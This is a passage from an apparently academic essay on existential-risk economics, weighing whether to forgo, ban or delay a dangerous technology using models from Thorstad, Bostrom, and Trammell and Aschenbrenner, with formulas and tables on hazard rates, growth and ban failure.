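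On the one-time view, the chance that a delay becomes permanent is almost as bad as an equal chance of extinction. Suppose that a moratorium would reduce the launch risk from 10% to 1%, and that the technology is essential to nearly all future value. Ignoring other hazards, the moratorium is worth having only if the chance that it never ends is below

$$1 - \frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 9\%.$$

This allowance is fairly generous, so a moratorium with a credible way to end it would easily pass the test, but one meant to last until everyone felt safe might not.

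### What the argument assumes

The one-time view depends most heavily on the assumption that the danger doesn't recur. MacAskill points out that if the risk of extinction is high and stays high, humanity can't expect a very long future, and the main reason for protecting that future disappears. The case for a gamble has the same problem, because surviving the gamble would not lead to the long future that was supposed to justify it.

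Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence as a single event. He acknowledges that it may really be a gradual series of advances and deployments, but expects the main considerations to carry over. They do if the risks across the series add up to a limited total. Otherwise, the much stricter threshold for a standing hazard applies.

The idea of a time of perils gives less support to using a particular technology than it might seem to. The civilisations that survive in Sagan's account do so partly by limiting what people may do, and those limits could well include forgoing some inventions. Ord expects safety to come largely from greater wisdom and better institutions. If he is right, a society might do better to wait for these before taking the risk. The case for using a technology depends on the danger from that technology being one-time, which a general hope that humanity will mature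 doesn't establish.

A less obvious assumption is that society can never get the gains in any other way. Suppose that cell reprogramming would make every century ten times as good, but that ordinary medicine would achieve the same improvement a thousand years later. If the only other hazards are natural, the break-even one-time risk drops from 90% to about 0.1%. This is because forgoing the technology now only delays the gains by a thousand years and, as we have already seen, delay loses little value when the future is long.

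Bostrom argues that if ageing research were about to reduce age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, most people already alive could wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower risk of death than 10 years of waiting carries today. Whether a technology has a safer substitute may therefore matter more than whether its benefits are ten or a hundred times as large.

The most controversial assumption is that society should maximise expected value even when doing so will probably destroy it. People often justify maximising expected value by saying that good and bad luck average out over many gambles, but humanity cannot gamble again after losing this one. At a 90% risk, nine out of ten such societies would be destroyed, and the tenth's success would not compensate them. Even Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills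 them immediately.

One reply is that ordinary caution doesn't change the result much. Economists often represent risk aversion by giving extra benefits less and less weight, so that an outcome worth $x$ counts as $x^{1-\gamma}$. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes $\gamma = 0.26$ from research on health decisions. If we apply the same value to whole futures, a future ten times as good counts as 5.5 times as good, and the break-even risk falls only from 90% to 82%. To lower it to 10%, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.95, and a future ten times as good would then count as only 11% better.

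I don't think this fully answers the objection, because someone might reasonably give special weight to avoiding ruin, however they value the good outcomes. A better reply is that society would rarely have to choose between taking a 90% risk and giving up the technology forever. If safety research works at all, a society that cares about the long future should spend decades or centuries on it first, and by then the risk would usually be far below 90%. The hard case is a technology that has no substitute and whose danger no amount of research can reduce. Expected value then favours the gamble, and a society that refuses it has to reject either the theory or the claim that the gains are so large.

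## The case for treating the danger as a standing hazard

If the danger returns every century, surviving the first century mostly means facing the second. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* develops this idea furthest, although it addresses a different question. Many longtermists believe both that reducing existential risk does an astronomical amount of good and that the risk is high, which Thorstad represents as 20% per century. He argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile unless the risk will soon fall. He accepts expected value and counts future people in full, so he disagrees with longtermists mainly about how long the danger lasts.

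### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad's Simple Model, which he takes from Ord, is the constant-risk formula given earlier. If every century is worth $v$ and carries a risk $r$ of extinction, the future is worth $v(1-r)/r$.

Suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves all later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through the century by $fr$. If humanity gets through, it has this century and everything that follows, which together are worth $v/r$. So the policy is worth

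$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The policy is more likely to save humanity in the more dangerous world, but the expected future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century. Removing all risk for the next $N$ centuries is worth $N$ centuries, because afterwards humanity faces the same danger as before.

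Pessimism weakens the case for the cut even more if we measure the cut in percentage points. A cut of one percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

### Growth in the value of later centuries

The Simple Model leaves out the possibility that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad therefore lets the $N$th century be worth $N$ times as much as the present one (linear growth) or $N^2$ times as much (quadratic growth). The future is then worth

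$$V_{\text{linear}} = \frac{v(1-r)}{r^2}, \qquad V_{\text{quadratic}} = \frac{v(1-r)(2-r)}{r^3},$$

and cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $fv/r$ or $fv(2-r)/r^2$. An appendix adds cubic growth, as in Tarsney's model. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
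| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth raises the value of cutting risk in every column, but by far more where the risk is low, because at 20% per century humanity is unlikely to reach the centuries in which most of the value lies. If the assumed risk is 0.2% instead of 20%, the same proportional cut is 100 times as valuable under linear growth and about 11,000 times as valuable under quadratic growth.

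Rapid growth may not happen either. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises longtermists for assuming that people will fill whatever space they can reach. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

Thorstad also slows the expansion in Tarsney's model of space settlement. Tarsney assumes that people spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad supposes that settlers need about a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on to the next star, some five light-years away. Tarsney had compared a project that improves humanity's chance of survival with one that helps people today, and found the survival project better if the risk of extinction was below 1.34% per century. With the slower expansion, the risk must be below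 0.145% per century for the survival project to be better.

### How short the danger must be, and how low it must fall

If the risk stays at $r$ for $N$ centuries and then drops permanently to $r_l$, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}.$$

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, and it can never exceed one century. Any astronomical value has to come from the second term, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. With a risk of 20% during the dangerous period, *High risk, low reward* gives these values for a cut of one-tenth, again in centuries:

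| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's prose credits a later risk of 0.1% with a value of 160 centuries, but the formula gives 16.)

Each additional dangerous century cuts the second term by about a fifth, so ten more reduce it about as much as a tenfold higher risk afterwards would. Without growth, a value of a million centuries would require a later risk of about 1.6 in 100 million per century if the danger lasts two centuries, and about 4 in 10 trillion if it lasts fifty. Growth would relax these requirements, but the danger would still have to end soon and leave very little risk behind.

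Yearly figures can make a risk look lower than it is. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per year sounds small, and Muñoz Morán uses it for the period after the time of perils. But it comes to about 1% per century, the top row of the table, and the chance of surviving a further million years at that rate is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-100} \approx 10^{-43}.$$

The same problem affects a well-known claim Bostrom made in 2013. He argued that if the Earth could support $10^{16}$ future lives over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this is a reduction in cumulative risk, which is much harder to achieve than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to stay below about 2 in a million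 for ten million centuries.

People alive today control very few of those centuries. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

### From reducing risk to forgoing a technology

Thorstad doesn't discuss forgoing a technology, and his result for a single century doesn't carry over to it, because permanent forgoing removes a danger from every century. It more closely resembles another case in *High risk, low reward*, in which a policy cuts the risk by a fraction $f$ in all centuries at once. Such a policy is worth

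$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{v}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20%, a permanent cut of one-tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, while a cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. The value grows without limit as $f$, the fraction by which the risk is cut, approaches 1.

A society that forgoes a technology reduces the total hazard from $b+h$ to $b$, so $f = h/(b+h)$. Leaving aside what the technology would have been good for, forgoing it is worth

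$$\frac{h}{b}\cdot\frac{v}{b+h} = \frac{v}{b}-\frac{v}{b+h}.$$

If cell reprogramming carries a hazard of 0.1 per century in a world that otherwise faces only the natural hazard of 1 in 8,700, removing its hazard permanently would add 8,690 centuries of expected survival. Removing it for a single century would add slightly less than one century.

Thorstad's conclusion about pessimism therefore needs to be split according to the source of the danger. Pessimism about the technology strengthens the case for forgoing it, because doing so avoids $h$, but pessimism about other dangers weakens that case. If other dangers already amount to 20% per century, forgoing cell reprogramming is worth less than two centuries.

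Thorstad illustrates how much these other dangers matter by reworking Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of what a $250 billion biosecurity programme would achieve. Suppose that the chance of a biological extinction is 2% per century and the programme permanently cuts that chance by a hundredth. If nothing else could end humanity for a million years, the programme would cost about 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If the risk from all sources were 20% per century, it would cost $50. If the cut lasted only for the present century, it would cost $250.

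A fair comparison also has to count what society gives up. Suppose that a restrained society faces only natural hazards and that its centuries never improve, so that its future is worth about 8,700 present centuries. A society that uses the technology gets growth, but it lives with a higher total risk $r$ forever. Under linear growth, the two futures are equally good when

$$\frac{1-r}{r^2} = \frac{1-b}{b},$$

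which gives a total risk of about 1.1% per century. The same comparison for quadratic growth gives about 6%.

| Growth the technology brings | Highest total risk per century | Centuries humanity can expect at that risk | Value of the future at a risk of 20%, in present centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.1% | 93 | 20 |
| Quadratic | 5.9% | 16 | 180 |
| Cubic | 15% | 6 | 2,420 |

These thresholds are much higher than the 0.1% that a society could accept for a technology that makes life ten times better, because growth amounts to a very large value ratio. At its break-even point, linear growth is worth as much as making every century 94 times as good from the start. But if the technology brought the 20% risk that pessimists estimate for this century, and that risk never fell, forgoing the technology would be better than even cubic growth. If the danger were one-time, society could accept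 a risk of about 99.99% in exchange for linear growth.

The comparison favours the technology by assuming that a society without it never progresses. If the restrained society had linear growth anyway and the technology made the growth quadratic, the highest acceptable total risk would be about 0.3% per century. (In the earlier calculation with Tarsney's model, growth lowered the tolerable hazard for this reason, since value grew with or without the technology.)

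However, the comparison assumes that the restrained society keeps its population. Geruso and Spears's projection has only 20 to 30 billion further births, which equals two or three centuries at ten billion lives per century. If the technology were the only way to prevent that decline, and if value depends on the number of people who live, a society could accept a total risk of 25% to 33% per century. This is weak evidence for using any particular technology, because the projection extends present fertility trends over two thousand years and a society has many other ways to encourage people to have children. But it shows that the case for forgoing a technology depends on whether the restrained society can sustain its population, as well as on whether it is safe.

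### Repeated draws from the urn

A series of one-time risks can behave like a standing hazard. Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, a grey one is a mixed blessing, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A shorter version of the argument, in the magazine Aeon, counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball and says humanity was lucky that they turned out to be hard to make. But "with each act of invention, humanity reaches anew into the urn", so that luck does not protect it from later draws.

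If a society makes $n$ draws per century, each with a probability $q$ of causing an existential catastrophe, its chance of surviving the century is $(1-q)^n$. This corresponds to a standing hazard of

$$h = -n\ln(1-q) \approx nq.$$

Ten draws per century, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk, produce a hazard of about 1% per century, even though each draw looks fairly safe.

The more draws a society will face, the less risk it should accept in each one. For a technology that makes every century ten times as good, the limit is 90% if there is only one draw. If there are several draws close together, the limit for each is 21% with ten draws, 2.3% with a hundred and 0.23% with a thousand. If the technology commits society to one draw per century forever, the limit for each is about 0.1%, and with ten per century it is about 0.01%.

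Only the extra draws that a technology causes count against it. If a society would invent dangerous things at the same rate without cell reprogramming, those draws belong to $b$. The urn argument is therefore stronger against technologies that speed up invention in general than against a technology with a single use.

Inventions are also permanent. The essay in Aeon points out that people would remember how to build an easily made nuclear weapon even after a collapse, and would rediscover how if they forgot. Suppose each century's inventions permanently add 0.1 percentage points to the hazard. The hazard is then 1% per century after ten centuries and 10% after a hundred. The expected future is about 40 centuries, compared with a thousand if the hazard stayed at 0.1%.

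Nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls, so the analogy doesn't show that the danger lasts forever. A long run of safe draws is some evidence that there are none. But if there is one, and society intends to draw every ball, each safe draw makes the next one more dangerous. With one black ball among a thousand, the risk is 0.1% on the first draw and 0.2% after 500 safe ones.

Bostrom's hypothesis is about what happens by default, and he also says that far more preventive policing and much stronger global governance could stabilise a vulnerable world. Not every black ball is an existential catastrophe in the sense that matters here, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a comparable economic collapse, and humanity could recover from that. The $q$ in the formula is therefore smaller than the probability of drawing a black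 ball.

### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's results may depend on his choice of a few simple cases and on his use of a century as the shortest unit of time. Muñoz Morán extends the models to single years and to twenty combinations of risk and growth. The table shows some of the results for a policy that cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. The values are in years of the present world.

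| Course of the risk | No growth | Linear growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| One time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 55,000 |
| Two times of perils | 0.007 | 0.7 | 44,000 |
| Gradual exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.6 |

These results largely support Thorstad. The same policy can be worth 100 million times more in one world than in another, and it has enormous value only when the risk falls sharply and value grows quickly. The policy is worth little more when risk declines gradually than when it stays constant, though that result depends on the rate of decline Muñoz Morán chose and on ending the calculation after 120,000 years.

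The results for two times of perils are less favourable to the standing-hazard view. A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the case for a valuable long future doesn't depend on danger coming exactly once. Anyone who wants to show that a technology is too dangerous to use has to argue that the danger keeps returning or lasts a very long time.

Muñoz Morán also suspects that the effects of a policy rarely last more than 50 years, because governments reverse policies, technology changes, and somebody else might have taken the same step later. If the risk is a constant 0.22% per year, though, a cut in risk that lasts 500 years still has about two-thirds of the value of a permanent one, and a cut that lasts 2,000 years has nearly all of it, because humanity probably wouldn't have survived much longer.

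For a society that faces only natural hazards, almost all the value of forgoing cell reprogramming depends on forgoing it permanently. Forgoing it for 50 years and then adopting it with its full hazard adds half a century to humanity's expected future, and forgoing it for a thousand years adds ten centuries. Gaining most of the 8,690 centuries would require restraint for hundreds of thousands of years. No human institution has lasted even a tenth of that time, so the full value of forgoing is hard to believe unless restraint becomes much easier to maintain than it has ever been.

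A more basic objection is that a constant risk is implausible. Under a permanent risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, a civilisation that had already lasted two million years would still have only a $10^{-43}$ chance of lasting another million. Any sensible observer would conclude that the risk was much lower. If people initially gave equal credence to yearly risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, then after 100,000 years of survival the odds would favour the lower figure by about 22,000 to 1.

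This is a good objection to treating any particular hazard rate as known. It doesn't show that the rate is low, because the civilisations that faced the higher risk no longer exist to observe anything. A society deciding today has only its initial credences, although even a small credence in lasting safety can greatly affect an expected-value calculation.

Thorstad's claim about the time of perils has become more cautious. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false". Later, in *High risk, low reward*, he argued only that three arguments for it, from growing wisdom, economic growth and space settlement, are inconclusive. The later claim is easier to defend but gives less support to forgoing a technology. A society without good reasons to expect the risk to fall has reason not to count on a safe future, but before giving up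 a very valuable technology for good, it would also want some positive evidence that the danger will last.

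## The case that forgoing the technology leaves a standing hazard in place

A society that forgoes cell reprogramming still faces the part of the background hazard, $b$, that comes from nuclear weapons and other existing technologies. Whether it is safe to forgo a new technology therefore depends partly on how large that hazard is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from this point in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They object that other economists weigh growth against survival as though stagnation were perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, further development can also lower risk, because it brings technical solutions sooner and makes society rich enough to want more safety. They conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. The December 2024 version gives the detailed mathematics.

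### Why a halt doesn't end the danger

In the simplest model, the hazard rate $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$. Each level combines dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, with protective ones, such as making vaccines, and the hazard is always above zero. Cumulative risk is then

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

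where $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology passes through level $A$. The second integral adds up the risk level by level. At each level, the risk is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there, so moving faster reduces it.

Suppose that technology takes a century to pass through a dangerous range in which the hazard is 0.2% a year. Humanity has an 82% chance of getting through. If technology moves twice as fast, the chance is 90%. If society stops inside the range for a thousand years, it has a 14% chance of surviving that long, and it would still have to cross the rest of the range to reach safety.

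This holds even when the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. In this model, an acceleration doesn't endanger the future, because society reaches the same dangers sooner and leaves them sooner. People living through it might think otherwise, because they would see the yearly hazard rise. But if technology jumps ahead only briefly and then falls back to its old path, society may spend extra time at a dangerous level without getting past it any earlier.

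A permanent halt fixes the hazard at its current level, which makes catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

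Faster progress helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and this first model gives no reason to expect that it will.

### Why wealth could make the world safer

The second model gives a reason for the hazard to fall. Aschenbrenner had already argued in a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that risk should rise and then fall as societies grow richer. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some expect pollution to follow one. People accept dirty factories when their society is poor because they badly need the goods, but as it grows rich they will give up some goods for cleaner air.

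In the joint paper, $A$ is also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share $x$ of it and give up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky methods of production. Consumption and the hazard are

$$C = Ax, \qquad \delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > 1.$$

A positive $\alpha$ means technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, and $\beta > 1$ means safety spending has diminishing returns.

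The most important condition is $\beta > \alpha$, which means that a society could make itself safer by holding consumption at its old level and spending everything it gains from new technology on safety. If this were false, consumption would have to fall to zero to avoid catastrophe, which would itself amount to destroying civilisation. The model therefore assumes that money can buy enough safety, and is used to study whether people would choose to buy it.

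The answer depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Let $v$ be the discounted value of civilisation's future. Once safety spending has begun, the best policy satisfies

$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v.$$

The left side is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the harm from the extra risk. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, while $v$ levels off at a maximum. The hazard must then fall towards zero, and it falls fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite.

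If $\gamma$ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consumption, so the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard declines in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. Long-run survival is possible only if $\gamma$ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

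The planner in this model doesn't need to be a longtermist. The condition for survival is the same at any constant discount rate, although a more patient society starts spending on safety earlier. Making society richer by some proportion affects safety policy about as much as reducing its impatience by the same proportion, so persuading people to care more about the future can partly replace growth.

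### How large the effect is

The simulation in the December 2024 paper starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats the 75th year as the present. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at the same rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the other parameters to fit the assumptions that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and that the hazard will peak about 25 years from now.

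Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe. If technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead, humanity skips ten years of risk, and its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

A ten-year halt does nearly the same harm. It adds about 0.01 to cumulative risk, which lowers the chance of survival from 65% to a little over 64%. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the one-time risk from a new technology by more than about one percentage point. The paper's argument is strong against permanent stagnation but fairly weak against a delay that makes the technology safer.

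With these parameters, the hazard peaks at about 0.18% a year and returns to its present level more than a century from now. In the long run, it falls by only 0.4% a year. About nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk in this "time of perils" comes after the peak. Consumption eventually grows by 0.8% a year, much more slowly than technology, because society devotes a growing share of its potential output to safety.

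Slow progress can be as fatal as no progress if it leaves cumulative risk unbounded. With these parameters, if technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the exponent would have to be at least slightly more than five to keep cumulative risk finite. Linear progress would not make people rich fast enough to do so.

The result also reverses if $\gamma$ is too low. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and the other parameters unchanged, continued growth eventually leads to a permanent hazard of 0.5% a year, under which humanity can expect to last 200 more years. A society that stopped at today's 0.1% could expect 1,000 years. Neither society survives forever, so a planner who cares only about the chance of permanent survival would be indifferent between them, but anyone who values the additional centuries would prefer to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten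 civilisation's life expectancy in this case.

### When the danger comes from development itself

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the hazard function:

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}\dot A^{\zeta}x^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ describes how the risk of each development changes when society attempts several at once. If $\zeta$ is 1, each development carries the same risk whether it happens alone or alongside others. Without any policy response, going faster then brings the same total risk sooner, as in Jones's Russian-roulette model. Going faster increases the total if $\zeta$ is above 1 and reduces it if $\zeta$ is below 1.

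For any $\zeta$ above zero, a complete halt is the safest path, because the hazard is zero when $\dot A$ is zero. A society that slows down still performs every dangerous experiment eventually, whereas one that stops never performs the later ones. The same paper can therefore support a permanent ban and also find that slowing down achieves nothing. Its conclusion about a halt reverses with the source of the danger, because a halt leaves society exposed indefinitely to the danger from what it already knows but avoids the danger from what it would have discovered.

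Most real societies face both dangers. As 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, quotes it, the December 2025 text allows that the safest growth rate may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". A simplified example shows why. Let $g$ be the speed of progress relative to today's, and suppose that the hazard from development rises with the square of the speed. The cumulative risk of crossing a given range of technology is

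$$X(g) = \frac{s}{g} + cg,$$

where $s$ is the risk from existing technology and $c$ the risk from development, both at today's speed. The safest speed is $\sqrt{s/c}$, which is always above zero if $s$ is.

But the safest speed, even if it is above zero, may be slower than today's. If $s$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 0.20, the safest speed is half of today's, and slowing to that speed raises the chance of getting across from 78% to 82%. Slowing to a tenth of today's speed lowers the chance to 59%. 2PM concludes that a pause only increases exposure, which is true only if the danger from development is small or a pause does nothing to reduce it.

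Policy can shift these results too. Once society is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk in the model as long as $\zeta$ is below $1 + \beta/(\gamma-1)$, rather than below 1. The threshold is higher because a single safety measure can cover many experiments. Wastewater monitoring, for example, can detect an outbreak from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates shared protection, and they don't claim to have studied transition risk thoroughly.

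### Giving up one technology while the rest advance

Forgoing cell reprogramming is a much smaller step than halting all progress. The paper's main result is about accelerating everything that affects risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that society can often speed up or delay particular technologies. For example, promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of research.

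They also say that their argument is not a case against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their model, growth helps survival largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. Banning a dangerous production method is one way to lower $x$, so the best policy could include many permanent bans. A ban is harder to justify if it slows progress in general or keeps society from developing something it needs for protection.

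Their optimism also depends on policy responding well. They give an example in which it doesn't respond at all. Suppose that safety measures improve at a fixed pace, so that the hazard is

$$\delta_t = A_t(1+t)^{-2},$$

while technology grows as $A_t = (1+t)^k$. If $k$ is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If $k$ is 1 or more, technology outruns safety and catastrophe is certain. But if technology stops at its initial level, cumulative risk is only 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. A halt doesn't doom society here, because laws and protective measures keep improving without new technology.

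This example seems closer to the choice about cell reprogramming than the model of complete stagnation does. A society that gives up one invention can still reduce its nuclear arsenal and build better defences against disease. Giving up the invention leaves the society stuck with a hazard only if nothing except that invention, or the wealth from it, could remove the hazard.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that society chooses policy well. One commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft worried that competition between countries could change the results. Another pointed out that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, society will face the extra risk from faster growth but may never receive the long-term benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by conventional economic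 standards, but reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the safety that wealth brings. A lasting failure of that kind is quite possible, since every country has an incentive to leave part of the cost of global safety to others.

According to *Summary*, a digest of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper makes risk depend on how much society consumes, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology, so spending less on goods might do little to reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model escapes this criticism, and it does make the hazard depend directly on technology. But it still assumes that giving up consumption reduces the hazard by a predictable amount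 at every level of technology. If a future weapon were cheap to make and impossible to defend against, even a very rich society might not be able to buy safety from it.

### How much danger would remain

How much hazard would remain after a halt is partly an empirical question. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter started from Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which give about a 19% chance of a human-made existential catastrophe within a century. To estimate the risk if growth stopped now, the commenter removed advanced AI and unforeseen dangers from that figure and reduced the risk of engineered pandemics, which left between 0.3% and 4%.

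Another commenter replied that most of Ord's risk comes from developments expected later in the century. If today's hazard is, say, 1% per century, and most of it comes from nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, a halt might lower it only to 0.8%. The two commenters disagree about how much a halt would reduce the risk but roughly agree about the risk that would remain. Both sets of numbers are illustrative, but they are far above the 1 in 8,700 per century used earlier for natural hazards.

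The table shows how much these higher background hazards raise the tolerable standing hazard. It applies the earlier formula, $h^* = (k-1)b$, to a technology that makes every century ten times as good.

| Background hazard if society forgoes the technology | Centuries humanity can expect | Highest standing hazard worth accepting, per century |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards only, 1 in 8,700 per century | 8,700 | 0.001 |
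| 0.3% per century | 333 | 0.027 |
| 0.8% per century | 125 | 0.072 |
| 4% per century | 25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% per year, as in the simulation | 10 | 0.9 |

The hazard of 0.1 per century from cell reprogramming is about a hundred times the tolerable level in the first row and well below it in the last two. The highest acceptable one-time risk is 90% in every row. All these figures assume that the background hazard never falls. If the society that forgoes the technology could expect to become safer without it, it would have more to lose, and the tolerable standing hazard would be lower.

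### Technologies that reduce the background hazard

The earlier formula for $p^*(h)$ also covers a technology that only protects against other dangers. If it lowers the background hazard from $b$ to $b'$, then $k = 1$ and $h = b' - b$, which gives

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{b'}{b}.$$

The largest one-time risk worth accepting equals the share of the background hazard $b$ that the technology removes. A tenfold cut in $b$ justifies a one-time risk of up to 90%. If cell reprogramming ended all danger from pandemics, but pandemics made up only 30% of $b$, the limit would be 30%.

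A safer substitute lowers this limit too. If slower and harmless means would provide the same protection after $D$ centuries, the break-even risk becomes

$$p^* = \left(1-e^{-bD}\right)\left(1-\frac{b'}{b}\right).$$

If the background hazard is 0.1 per century and a safe alternative is one century away, the highest one-time risk worth accepting for a tenfold cut in that hazard falls from 90% to about 9%. Existing dangers therefore justify an extreme gamble only if they would otherwise last a very long time.

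### Bans that fail

A society that decides to forgo a technology may be unable to keep to that decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses the mathematician John von Neumann's view that prohibiting technology was "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age", partly because invention is hard to separate from the science beneath it. The paper argues that even if he was right, spending a few years developing safer technologies first could be very valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon. Neither argument includes a rate at which bans fail, but the effect of any given rate is easy to calculate.

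Let a ban fail at a constant rate $\lambda$ per century, and suppose that society then faces the same gamble it would have faced at the start. Until the ban fails, each century is worth $u$. When it fails, society receives $V_{\text{use}}$, the value of using the technology. The ban is therefore worth

$$V_{\text{ban}} = \int_0^\infty e^{-(b+\lambda)t}\left(u+\lambda V_{\text{use}}\right)dt = \frac{u+\lambda V_{\text{use}}}{b+\lambda}.$$

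Subtracting the value of using the technology now, and writing $V_{\text{forgo}}$ for $u/b$, gives

$$V_{\text{ban}}-V_{\text{use}} = \frac{b}{b+\lambda}\left(V_{\text{forgo}}-V_{\text{use}}\right).$$

An unreliable ban has the same break-even risk as permanent forgoing, so it is better than using the technology exactly when permanent forgoing is. But the gain or loss from the ban is only $b/(b+\lambda)$ times as large.

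The table shows the effect for cell reprogramming with a standing hazard of 0.1 per century and a tenfold gain, measured in centuries without the technology.

| Average life of the ban | Natural hazards only | Background hazard of 0.1 per century |
|---|---|---|
| Never fails | gain of 8,600 | loss of 40 |
| 10,000 years | gain of 98 | loss of 36 |
| 1,000 years | gain of 9.9 | loss of 20 |
| 100 years | gain of 1.0 | loss of 3.6 |

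Unreliability costs far more in an otherwise safe world than in a dangerous one.

In practice, the gamble is unlikely to stay the same during a ban, because researchers may make the technology safer or secret laboratories may develop it with less care. Even a small change can determine whether the ban is worthwhile. Suppose using the technology is worth twice as much as forgoing it forever, and the ban lasts a century on average. If the only background hazards are natural, the ban is worthwhile if it raises the value of the eventual gamble by more than 0.006%. With a background hazard of 0.1 per century, the improvement has to exceed 5%, for example by raising the chance of a safe introduction from 90% to more than 94.5%.

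*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how a pause in AI development could reduce later risk. In the model, what a laboratory learns from safety research during the pause protects every later system, but a laboratory that uses the pause only to serve customers learns nothing about safety.

In Gan's scenario, developing at full speed leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Doing the safety research first, and finishing no more than a year late, reduces this to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. These numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. But an improvement a tenth as large would easily justify a ban of a few years, even one that everybody expected to fail.

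## The case from welfare economics, with discounting and limited gains

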